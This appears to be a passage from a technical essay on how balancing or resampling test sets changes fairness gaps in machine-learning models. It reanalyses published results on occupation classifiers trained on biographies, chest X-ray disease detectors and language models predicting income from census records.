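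The published precision figures are not all consistent. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) tested the same kind of RoBERTa classifier on a subsampled test set and reported a positive correlation of 0.40. Its precision gaps summed to only 0.015, or about a twentieth of a percentage point per occupation. That is hard to reconcile with true positive rate gaps averaging more than eight points, so the paper probably calculated precision differently. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) again found a negative correlation, this time with BERT, another language model. The correlation was −0.90 and the gaps summed to 3.80. One of the paper's debiasing methods, combined with deleting gendered words, cut the sum to 2.18, but the correlation was still −0.72, so it can stay strong even when the gaps become much smaller.

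### Arithmetic and other causes

Most of the change in independence comes from the change in the test set's makeup, because independence is a version of demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier fails on the original test set.

Arithmetic can also make the two balanced sets disagree, because they contain different mixes of occupations. Subsampling discards most nurses but hardly any physicians, since about half of the physicians are women. Oversampling nearly doubles the nurses. The ratio of nurses to physicians is therefore almost ten times as high in the oversampled set as in the subsampled one. In the example, this alone makes the precision gap four times as large after subsampling, and Orgad and Belinkov's gaps are also larger on the subsampled set. (The mix of other occupations can also alter an occupation's false positive rate, since that rate pools the other 27. Here it hardly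 moved.)

Sufficiency is harder to explain. Oversampling lowered it from 1.94 to 0.74, while subsampling raised it to 9.15. The mix of occupations probably accounts for part of the difference, but small numbers may matter too. The test set, a quarter of the data, would include only about 34 female rappers, and subsampling would leave the same number of male rappers. With so few people, the classifier may never predict some occupations for one gender. According to the documentation for AllenNLP's *fairness_metrics*, the software Orgad and colleagues used, the usual distance measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, then gives no valid number. For sufficiency they switched to Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the categories are, although occupations have no natural order. An evaluator could separate the two causes by keeping every test biography and weighting the biographies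 to match the subsampled mix. Any remaining difference from the subsampled score would come from discarding data.

Neither cause explains the fall in separation from 2.27 to 0.23 on the oversampled set, which most likely comes from a difference in how the scores were calculated. Separation compares each gender with the pooled distribution for the occupation, so changing the gender shares does change the score. But if predictions within each cell stay the same, balancing can shrink an occupation's score by a factor of at most about 2.6, the limit for dietitians, who have the most uneven gender mix. The reported score fell by a factor of about ten, and noise from oversampling would tend to raise it.

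Results also vary with the size of the training set. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained 200 models on samples of 10,000 to 120,000 biographies and found that common bias measures were unreliable for models with small training sets.

### Which test set is "correct"?

Orgad and Belinkov argue that balanced test sets are preferable because a dataset for measuring a model's bias should itself be as unbiased as possible. The example supports them for precision, since the balanced sets give the unbiased classifier a gap of zero, while the original set makes it look more biased than the biased classifier.

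However, a balanced test set would mislead a recruiter searching a population like the original test set. In the example, 24% of the men whom the classifier calls nurses are not nurses, compared with 8% of the women, but on both balanced sets, nurse predictions for women appear less reliable than those for men.

The effect on representation also depends on each gender's actual share of the occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if the rarer gender in an occupation has the lower true positive rate, its share of the correctly identified people is smaller than its share of the occupation. In the example, men are 10% of the nurses but 8.6% of the nurses the classifier correctly identifies. Even the original test set may not give a recruiter the right figure, because people with online biographies differ from the overall workforce, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. The recruiter would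 need to weight the results to match their own candidates.

As on the Adult data, the balancing method also affects the scores. The subsampled and oversampled versions both meet Orgad and Belinkov's definition, but their sufficiency scores differ by a factor of twelve.

Male and female nurses can also differ in other ways, even when their numbers are equal. Orgad and colleagues removed names and pronouns, then looked for words that still predicted a nurse's gender. "Midwife" predicted women, and "emergency" and "forces" predicted men. If a classifier recognises midwives more easily than emergency nurses, it may miss more male nurses even if it ignores gender.

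A model can also have a small gap on a balanced test set and still encode gender bias. When Orgad and colleagues subsampled the training data too, the correlation for true positive rates fell from 0.76 to 0.32, with accuracy unchanged at 86.1%. They then retrained only the model's final layer on the original data, and the correlation rose to 0.70. The model's internal features still contained enough information about gender for the bias to return.

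Orgad and Belinkov also advise researchers to report many measures or justify their choice. Of the 36 papers they reviewed, only two used more than three measures of bias on a practical task. This advice is better supported than a general preference for balanced sets, because a reader who saw only the true positive rate gaps would not know that the precision gap had reversed.

### Biography tests in 2025 and 2026

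Orgad and Belinkov followed their own advice in *BLIND* and tested every model on a subsampled balanced set. Recent studies have followed that advice inconsistently, though some have little need to.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) controls the gender mix most directly. Its test set has 291 paralegals and 291 attorneys, and the researchers edit the gender references in the biographies to create any mix. Before editing, the paralegals were 48 men and 243 women, and the attorneys were 243 men and 48 women. Using the same biography for a woman or a man avoids the problem of male and female nurses having different specialties. But the test covers only two occupations, and the paralegals include only biographies that the editing program could rewrite for both genders.

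Balancing matters less for studies that compare women and men within each occupation. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) uses the test split of 99,000 biographies and measures how similarly a model represents women and men in the same profession. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares accuracy within professions on 19,600 biographies. The main risk in that comparison is noise from small groups. If the sample has the same composition as the full dataset, it includes only about seven female rappers. Noise also affects the study's summary measure, which squares each profession's gap before averaging. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) limits noise by keeping only occupations with at least 200 test biographies of each gender. It also weights the comparison to make the two groups more alike.

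*Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) charts the gender and occupation imbalances in the training, validation and test data. It recommends oversampling or adjusting the training loss to even out performance across occupations. These recommendations concern training, not the choice of test set.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses a reduced version of the dataset. Its unmodified Llama 3.1 model correctly predicts the occupations of 76.39% of women, 69.16% of men and 72.44% of everyone. These figures imply that about 45% of the biographies describe women, so the test set can't have equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. Some of the seven-point difference in accuracy may be because women more often work in occupations that are easy to recognise. The study also reports true positive rate gaps, which avoid this problem when they are calculated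 within occupations.

The warning applies most clearly to *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which tests 16 language models on 30,000 randomly chosen biographies, 46.1% of them about women. Its fairness gap is the distance between the distributions of predicted occupations for women and men, a version of demographic parity for many classes. Because women and men in this test set hold different jobs, the measure penalises a perfect classifier but not one that gives everyone the same occupation. SmolLM2-1.7B has a gap of 13.3 points but identifies only 28.7% of occupations correctly, while Qwen2.5-0.5B identifies 47.1% correctly and has a gap of 28.3 points. Despite its lower accuracy, SmolLM2-1.7B is the study's best choice under some settings. Balancing the genders within each occupation would stop the measure from penalising a model for predicting the difference in jobs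 correctly.

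## Chest X-rays: group gaps that shrink after resampling

Balancing the biographies barely changed the true and false positive rates, as expected when an evaluator changes only the sizes of the cells. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) followed up earlier reports that X-ray classifiers make different errors for different groups of patients. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, they resampled two sets of X-rays, and the true and false positive rates did change. One racial gap almost closed, but another remained.

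### The worry about "no finding"

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict 14 labels on public chest X-ray datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, they compared true positive rates across six racial groups. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 22.6 points, ranging from 11.9 for "no finding" to 44.0 for pneumonia. Noise probably inflated these gaps, since Lum and colleagues showed that estimates of best-to-worst gaps come out too large, and Native American patients made up only 0.3% of the data.

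In a follow-up, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) focused on "no finding", the label for an X-ray with no sign of disease. A false positive for this label is an ill person whom the classifier calls healthy. If a hospital used the classifier to decide which patients a doctor sees first, that person would wait longer. They found higher false positive rates on MIMIC-CXR for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

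The same groups had lower false negative rates, meaning that the classifier called their healthy members ill less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the classifier called members of these groups healthy too often, rather than simply being less accurate for them. Precision showed a different pattern, as it did with the biographies. A "no finding" prediction was more likely to be right for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer young patients were ill.

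Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that a single threshold would produce such gaps whenever groups differ in age or health. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, 9% of X-rays of Black women over 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 21% for Black women under 40. A classifier that has learned this pattern is more likely to label younger women healthy, whether or not they are.

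### Matching race, age and disease

Glocker and two of his co-authors on the 2023 study had written that critique, and the study tested it. It used 127,118 CheXpert scans from 42,884 patients and 183,207 MIMIC-CXR scans from 43,209 patients. More than three-quarters of the scans in each collection were of White patients. For each collection, Glocker and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to predict 14 labels. They analysed two of these labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. For each of the two, they set one threshold that gave a false positive rate of 20% over the whole patient population.

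They then sampled the held-out scans with replacement to create new test sets with equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients, controlling for differences in age and disease prevalence. Each table entry gives the rate for White patients, then for Black patients.

| Label and dataset | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, resampled | True positive rate, original | True positive rate, resampled |
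|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | 20%, 23% | 20%, 20% | 79%, 84% | 80%, 81% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19%, 25% | 20%, 21% | 75%, 80% | 74%, 77% |
| Effusion, CheXpert | 21%, 16% | 21%, 18% | 77%, 71% | 78%, 72% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22%, 15% | 22%, 16% | 84%, 79% | 85%, 80% |

After resampling, the mean equalized odds gap between Black and White patients for "no finding" fell from 4 points to 0.5 on CheXpert and from 5.5 to 2 on MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, it fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 on CheXpert and from 6 to 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold, changed by no more than 0.01 for Black patients in any of the four comparisons.

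For effusion, Black patients had a lower false positive rate but more missed disease. The network missed 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in White patients on the original CheXpert test set, and 28% and 22% on the resampled set. The equal opportunity gap therefore stayed at 6 points on CheXpert, and it stayed at 5 on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the "no finding" gap on CheXpert came mainly from the makeup of the test set, but that the networks did perform differently on effusion in Black patients.

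The resampled figures look more precise than they are. The CheXpert test set has only 312 "no finding" scans of Black patients. The 95% interval for their true positive rate is 80% to 88% on the original set but 80% to 82% on the resampled one, although resampling added only copies of the same scans.

Resampling by race also opened a gap between the sexes. On CheXpert, the true positive rate for "no finding" was 79% for both women and men before resampling, but 78% for women and 82% for men afterwards. The preprint *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar change for a second network, ResNet-34, whose gap grew from 3 percentage points to 7. A test set matched on race, age and disease can still be unbalanced in other ways.

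### Why the error rates moved

Two things could have moved the error rates: a new threshold, or a different mix of patients within the cells.

Glocker and colleagues do not state whether they reset the threshold after resampling, but their results suggest that they did. On the resampled sets, where the three racial groups are equally large, the groups' false positive rates average exactly the 20% target for both labels on both datasets. On the original sets, the same unweighted averages range from about 19% to 21%.

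However, a new threshold can't explain most of the change, because it would move every group's rates in the same direction. On MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for "no finding" rose by one percentage point for White patients and fell by four for Black patients. The main cause must be a change in which patients were in each cell.

Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the other groups in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR. When Glocker and colleagues plotted the CheXpert network's outputs, younger patients clustered towards "no finding". Matching on age replaced some of the younger Black patients in each cell with copies of older ones, whom the network was less likely to label "no finding".

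A rough calculation shows how large a gap this kind of learning can produce. Suppose the scores of healthy and ill patients follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages *d* apart. If the classifier takes account of how common healthy X-rays are in each group, a single threshold on its predicted probabilities amounts to a different cut-off on the evidence for each group:

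difference in cut-off = log(ratio of the groups' odds of being healthy) / *d*

In the MIMIC-CXR test set, the odds of "no finding" are 1.41 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. An AUC of 0.85 implies that *d* is 1.47, so the cut-off is 0.23 lower for Black patients. Given the 19% false positive rate for White patients, the formula predicts a false positive rate of 26% and a true positive rate of 79% for Black patients. The observed rates were 25% and 80%.

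The same calculation for effusion on CheXpert predicts rates of 15% and 69%, and the observed rates are 16% and 71%. In the other two cases, it overstates the gaps by a few percentage points. All four original gaps are therefore about the same size as or smaller than those of a classifier that had learned how common each label is in each group.

The calculation does not show which features the network used to learn this. Matching on age and disease removed most of the "no finding" gap, so the network may have relied largely on signs of age there. The effusion gap remained after matching. The network could have used signs of race, but effusions in Black patients might also have been smaller or more often mislabelled.

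**Other diseases.** Ill patients, whose scans lack the "no finding" label, have many different conditions, some much easier to see than others. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, 38% of the White patients' scans without this label show an effusion, compared with 26% of the Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusion was relatively uncommon among the ill patients their classifiers misclassified as healthy, which suggests that it is one of the easier conditions to detect.

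Suppose a classifier wrongly calls 3% of ill patients with effusion and 29% of other ill patients healthy, regardless of race. Its false positive rate would be 19% for White patients and 22% for Black patients, because effusion is more common among the ill White patients. This invented example reproduces half of the six-point gap on MIMIC-CXR, even though the classifier treats patients with the same disease alike. Equalising the share of effusions in each racial group would remove that part of the gap.

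Glocker and colleagues adjusted for age and disease together, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Matching on one at a time, with the threshold fixed, would separate the effects.

### Training on the other hospital's patients

As a cross-check, Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's original test set. The gaps hardly changed:

| Test set and label | Training data | False positive rate, White patients | False positive rate, Black patients |
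|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, effusion | CheXpert | 21% | 16% |
| CheXpert, effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 20% | 17% |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | CheXpert | 19% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 22% | 15% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | CheXpert | 22% | 14% |

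They took this as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients, not from bias learned in training. It does make a quirk of one hospital's training data an unlikely cause. But a network could have learned the same association between race and disease from either hospital's data, because both training sets are skewed in the same direction. In both, "no finding" is more common among Black patients than White patients (10% against 8% in CheXpert and 40% against 29% in MIMIC-CXR), and effusion is less common.

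Another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect this. They trained a network to predict race and sex as well as disease, which made its internal features carry much more information about race. On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, this network's true positive rate for effusion was 86% for White patients and 74% for Black patients, a gap of 12 points, compared with 5 for the ordinary network. On CheXpert, the gap grew only from 6 points to 8. Retraining the ordinary network with different random seeds typically changed its results by about half a point, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the MIMIC-CXR increase.

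Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race to detect disease, because the directions in its internal features that best separated the races were mostly different from those that separated healthy from ill patients. They cautioned that their plots could miss weak associations. In statistical tests, they also found that the network's effusion scores differed between Black and White patients.

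In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 versions of a CheXpert classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, to test whether encoding race is linked to unfairness. They encouraged some versions to encode race and discouraged others. Versions that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger equalized odds gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer versions detected cardiomegaly as well as the original.

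Brown and colleagues ran a similar experiment on effusion and age, using data from a third collection. Networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair when the training data linked age to effusion, but not when the researchers removed that link by subsampling. A gap can therefore come from what a network learned in training, and a resampled test set alone will not reveal this.

### Which patients should the score describe?

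A hospital with patients like those in MIMIC-CXR needs the original figures, just as a recruiter needs figures for the real mix of candidates. If the hospital adopts the network and its threshold, it should expect the network to label as healthy about 25% of scans from ill Black patients and 19% of scans from ill White patients, rather than the resampled 21% and 20%.

The resampled figures are more useful to a developer looking for the cause of a gap. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that a gap can harm patients equally whatever its cause, but point out that the remedy differs. If the groups differ only in age and disease prevalence, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds. If doctors have overlooked disease more often in one group, the recorded labels are wrong, and someone has to label the X-rays again.

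Adjusting the thresholds is difficult because data on small groups is often scarce. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that equalising both error rates may require deliberately making predictions worse for some groups.

Matching on age also treats age as an acceptable explanation for a racial gap. That is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a network uses race. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that classifiers underdiagnose younger patients, among other groups, and matching does not correct this. If a network misses disease in young people, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, more of them will go without timely treatment even if the network does not use race.

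Neither test set can show whether the labels are right. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and on a sample that radiologists checked, its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and a perfect score is 1.) Bernhardt and colleagues explain how biased labels could reverse the result. If doctors had wrongly recorded some ill patients as healthy, a network that reproduced the mistake would look accurate, while one that detected the disease would be marked wrong.

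### Gaps across hospitals and newer models

Later studies mostly measure gaps on each hospital's own mix of patients, without matching patients on age and disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other datasets. In five of the 16 combinations of label and protected attribute they examined, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness on MIMIC-CXR had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

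In one example, a "no finding" network trained on CheXpert had almost the same false positive rate for women and men on that dataset (a gap of −0.1 points). On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly called women healthy more often than men, with a gap of 3.2 points. The network was the same, so the change came from the new data or the threshold. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset by maximising F1, which depends on how common the label is. "No finding" applies to 10% of their CheXpert images and 40% of their MIMIC-CXR images, so the threshold probably changed too. As in the resampling experiment, a new threshold can't easily explain why the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

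Other results in the 2024 study suggest that the test set is not the only cause of the gaps. Networks that encoded a protected attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 when the attribute was race and the task was detecting effusion. Across 42 tests on other hospitals' data, the networks that encoded the least about the attribute also had smaller gaps than those that had been fairest on MIMIC-CXR. This would be hard to explain if the gaps came only from differences between the test patients.

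Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared three radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of from disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected disease about as well as the radiologists but had larger gaps between groups in how much disease it missed. Because the radiologists read the same images, an unusual mix of patients can't by itself explain the model's larger gaps.

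The sample is too small for much confidence in the size of the difference, though. If it had the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 of the images would be of Black patients, and fewer still would show any given disease. The study also reports p-values that are implausibly small for so few images, including one around 10⁻¹³¹. The test may have treated 1,000 bootstrap redraws as independent observations.

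On MIMIC-CXR, where Yang and colleagues had far more images, CheXzero's false positive rate for "no finding" (how often it wrongly called patients healthy) was about 20 points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The 2025 study also found significant differences between groups in how common the labels were and in the images themselves, so part of this gap may have the same causes as the gap that shrank after resampling.

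Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to separate the patient information that models encode from the information they use. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features of pretrained models to detect ten findings in MIMIC-CXR, then removed the part of the features that linearly predicted race. Before removal, a linear classifier could distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing that information lowered the AUC for detecting the findings by only 0.0015 and barely changed the racial gap in AUC, from 0.071 to 0.070. When they also removed information about two heart conditions, the gap widened to 0.079.

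This is evidence against a simple racial shortcut in these classifiers, but not against every use of race. A more flexible classifier could still identify race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91, and a hospital that adapts the whole model to its own data might end up with a classifier that uses race.

Kim and colleagues link the remaining gap to differences of up to 20 percentage points in how common the findings are across racial groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUC compares the scores of positives and negatives and does not depend on how many there are of each. The disease may look different across groups, for instance because it is more advanced in one of them. Noise also widens the reported gap, because the gap is the highest group's AUC minus the lowest's, calculated separately for each finding, and some groups are small. Averaged over all findings, the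 four groups' AUCs differ by at most 0.015, from 0.752 to 0.767.

The gaps are wider when the classifiers give yes-or-no answers. At the thresholds Kim and colleagues chose, false positive rates differed by 14 to 17 percentage points between age groups and between racial groups, while the gaps in AUC were 0.05 to 0.07. With a single threshold, differences in age and health between groups produce unequal error rates even when the classifier ranks patients about equally well in every group.

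## Language models on census records: balanced tests that make models look fairer

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets because such sets give a truer picture of a model's bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* that balanced sets can make a model look fairer than it is. Earlier studies had used large language models to predict income from census records and reported that well-chosen examples made the predictions accurate and fair. Li and colleagues attribute much of this apparent fairness to test sets with equal numbers in every cell. Their evidence is convincing for the demographic parity gap. For the other two gaps they measured, the cause seems to be different. Judging by their own figures, their comparison test sets had too few people in some cells.

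### How a language model predicts income

Li and colleagues turn each record in the Adult dataset into a line of text that lists the person's age, occupation, sex and other attributes. Each prompt describes the task, gives 16 of these records with the correct answers, and ends with a new record. The model must then say whether that person earns more or less than $50,000 a year. It learns only from the prompt, and its parameters do not change. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI.

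They compared eight methods of reducing bias, which differ only in the examples:

- **Random:** examples drawn at random from the training data.
- **Flipped labels:** examples with some of the answers deliberately reversed, to weaken the link between group and income.
- **S1, S2 and S3:** equal numbers from all four cells (S1), only the disadvantaged group with half of each label (S2), or only high earners from the disadvantaged group (S3).
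- **FCG-S1, FCG-S2 and FCG-S3:** the same three mixes, but with examples chosen by a search. FCG first clusters the training records, then repeatedly tries sets of examples and favours those that gave accurate and fair predictions.

The baseline was a prompt with no examples.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared these methods with eight conventional ones, such as altering the training data or adjusting a classifier's predictions afterwards. They used income, reoffending and credit data with the original mix of people. Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the conventional methods' average gaps were about half as large or smaller, and their average accuracy was 11.1% higher in relative terms. But almost three-quarters of the difference in the equal opportunity gap came from race in the reoffending data. On Adult, the conventional methods had an average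 equal opportunity gap between the sexes of 9.3 points and an accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 10.3 points and 78.5% for the language model.

Stronger models did not change the overall result on Adult. Li and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Training GPT-4o-mini and another small model on the full training data helped much more than putting examples in the prompt. The trained models performed about as well as the conventional methods but cost more to train.

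### The same methods on two kinds of test set

To explain why earlier studies had been more favourable, Li and colleagues scored GPT-4o-mini on two kinds of test set, each with 512 Adult records. One had 128 records in every cell. The other was drawn at random, which roughly kept the original mix. They drew each kind three times and averaged the results.

Moving from the balanced to the random test sets raised the average demographic parity gap by 138.4%, the equal opportunity gap by 49.7% and the equalized odds gap (mean) by 36.2%. Gaps were significantly smaller on the balanced test in four of the six combinations of gap and protected attribute (66.7%). The table gives each method's result on the balanced test, then on the random one. Accuracy comes from the test sets for sex, and the gaps are in percentage points.

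| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap, sex | Demographic parity gap, race | Equal opportunity gap, sex | Equal opportunity gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73.7%, 78.5% | 14.3, 25.8 | 17.5, 19.2 | 14.8, 15.8 | 20.3, 25.6 |
| Random | 74.5%, 79.3% | 8.1, 15.2 | 3.7, 12.1 | 11.2, 4.2 | 7.6, 22.0 |
| Flipped labels | 72.7%, 74.1% | 0.9, 10.2 | 3.9, 9.5 | 2.9, 2.8 | 6.5, 16.2 |
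| S1 | 75.7%, 74.9% | 3.5, 13.2 | 4.3, 10.4 | 3.9, 6.0 | 8.1, 6.7 |
| S2 | 74.6%, 75.3% | 6.8, 16.9 | 3.0, 11.1 | 6.5, 8.6 | 5.5, 15.9 |
| S3 | 74.4%, 79.6% | 4.3, 16.5 | 6.0, 11.4 | 4.7, 3.1 | 10.7, 20.1 |
| FCG-S1 | 67.3%, 82.9% | 4.2, 12.0 | 4.8, 13.3 | 7.0, 16.1 | 7.6, 20.8 |
| FCG-S2 | 74.1%, 81.0% | 15.9, 21.5 | 4.6, 13.7 | 20.6, 15.1 | 7.8, 19.8 |
| FCG-S3 | 70.7%, 84.2% | 8.3, 14.4 | 3.5, 2.9 | 11.7, 8.0 | 7.0, 8.0 |

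The balanced test made most methods look fairer but less accurate. It also changed their accuracy rankings. FCG-S3 fell from first on the random test to second to last on the balanced one, while S1 rose from second to last to first. FCG-S3 rarely predicts a high income. Its scores on the random test imply that it recognises about 96% of low earners but slightly under half of high earners, which helps its accuracy when most people are low earners. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about three-quarters of the time on a random test, roughly as often as S1 and S2 were.

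The demographic parity gap rose for both sex and race, but the equal opportunity gap rose only for race. For sex, its average over the eight methods fell slightly, from 8.6 points to 8.0.

### Why the demographic parity gap had to rise

The demographic parity gap depends on how common high incomes are in each group, and in Adult they are 19.45 points more common among men than among women. If a model's true and false positive rates stay the same, moving from equal cells to the original mix adds approximately

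difference in high-income shares × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

to the gap, apart from a smaller effect from giving false positives more weight. On the balanced test, the eight methods averaged 73% accuracy, so their true positive rates exceeded their false positive rates by about 46 points. The formula predicts a rise of 0.1945 × 46, or 8.9 points. The average gap between the sexes actually rose by 8.5 points, from 6.5 to 15.0.

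Li and colleagues are right that a company required to meet demographic parity cannot rely on the balanced figure. But even a model with the same error rates for both sexes would have a gap of about nine points on the random test, so a gap there doesn't show that the balanced test hid errors against women.

### About 19 high-earning women

This arithmetic can't explain a larger equal opportunity or equalized odds gap, because changing the sizes of the cells doesn't change the expected error rates within them. The model also processes one test record at a time, so the mix of other records can't influence its answer.

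The random test sets, however, have very few people in some cells. Women make up 32.5% of the cleaned Adult data in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, and *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that 12% of them are high earners. A random draw of 512 people should therefore include about 166 women, of whom only 18 to 20 are high earners, compared with 128 in the balanced test. The problem is worse for race. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) counts 6,319 non-white people among 45,222, so a random draw contains about 72. If about 16% of them are high earners, the true positive rate for non-white people is calculated from about 11 records.

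As Lum and colleagues showed, noise inflates absolute gaps. Suppose the model recognises 62% of high earners in every group, roughly the average that the random-test scores imply. With no real difference between groups, the equal opportunity gap would still average:

| Comparison | Balanced test of 512 | Random test of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5 points | 10 points |
| Non-white and white people | 5 points | 12 points |

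Averaging three draws does not remove this inflation if the absolute values are taken first.

Li and colleagues' main experiment used the same model and methods on the original mix of people, so if that mix causes larger gaps, they should appear there too. Li and colleagues describe the test split as a fifth of the cleaned data, or about 9,000 records. The table gives averages over the eight methods, in percentage points.

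| Gap | 512 balanced records | 512 random records | About 9,000 records, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, sex | 6.5 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Demographic parity, race | 4.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Equal opportunity, sex | 8.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Equal opportunity, race | 7.6 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Equalized odds (mean), sex | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Equalized odds (mean), race | 6.1 | 10.7 | 6.6 |

The demographic parity gaps on the small random test are close to those on the large one, as they should be if the mix of people determines them. The other two gaps for race differ more between these tests. The equal opportunity gap for race is 16.2 points on the 512 random records and 7.0 on the large test set, even though both have the same expected mix. The balanced test gives 7.6 points, much closer to the large test set's result.

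Noise could account for most of the excess. If the true gap for race is 7 points, the average measured gap should be about 8 on the balanced test and 13 on the random one. The remaining difference of about three points is smaller than the likely error of an average over three draws, about six points if all methods were scored on the same draws. For sex, the same calculation predicts a rise from about 10.5 to 13 points. That rise did not happen, but a miss of that size is also unsurprising with so few draws.

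The significance tests don't rule out this explanation. Each test compared 27 values per kind of test set, from nine prompting methods on each of three draws. If all nine methods used the same draws, an unlucky selection of 11 non-white high earners would have affected all of them, and the 27 values would not be independent.

This is an inference from Li and colleagues' published averages, not something they tested. The prompts in the two experiments may also have contained different examples. If the researchers kept the model's answers for the large test split, they could settle the matter without asking it anything new:

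1. Score the answers with the original cell shares, then weight the four cells equally. The equal opportunity gap will be identical, and the demographic parity gap will change.
2. Draw 512 records from the same answers thousands of times, both at random and with 128 per cell, and average the absolute gaps. If small cells are responsible, the random draws will give a much larger equal opportunity gap than the full set.

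With new queries, a random test would need about 3,500 records to include as many high-earning women as the balanced test, and probably almost 6,000 to include as many non-white high earners.

### Why earlier studies balanced their tests

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gives a good reason for using a test set in which high incomes are equally common among men and women. It aimed to measure "the bias induced from the training context", meaning the effect of the examples in the prompt. If high incomes were more common among men in the test set, part of the demographic parity gap would come from that difference rather than from the examples.

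The researchers put 32 examples in each prompt and kept the test set balanced. GPT-4's demographic parity gap was 10 points when high incomes were equally common among the men and women in the examples, and 28 points when all the men were high earners and all the women low earners. The test set had only 200 records, but its mix was the same both times, so a change in that mix can't explain the difference.

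Another experiment in the same study shows what can go wrong when the mix of high and low earners among men and women changes. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's demographic parity gap was 17 points on a balanced test set. It was 31 points when the share of high earners was 50 points higher among men than women, and 46 when all the men were high earners and all the women low earners. The researchers later report that 16 balanced examples cut the gap from 46 points to 25 on the test set with the 50-point difference, but they had earlier given 31 points for that set and 46 for the completely skewed one.

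The accuracy figures suggest a mix-up. If a test set has equal numbers of men and women, and all the men but none of the women are high earners, then

accuracy = (1 + demographic parity gap) / 2

A gap of 46 points implies 73% accuracy, and GPT-4's reported gap of 71 points implies 85.5%. Both implied accuracies match the published ones exactly. The reported 21-point improvement for GPT-3.5 therefore probably comes from comparing two different test sets. On the same kind of test set, the gap fell from 31 points to 25, a drop that could easily be due to chance with 200 records.

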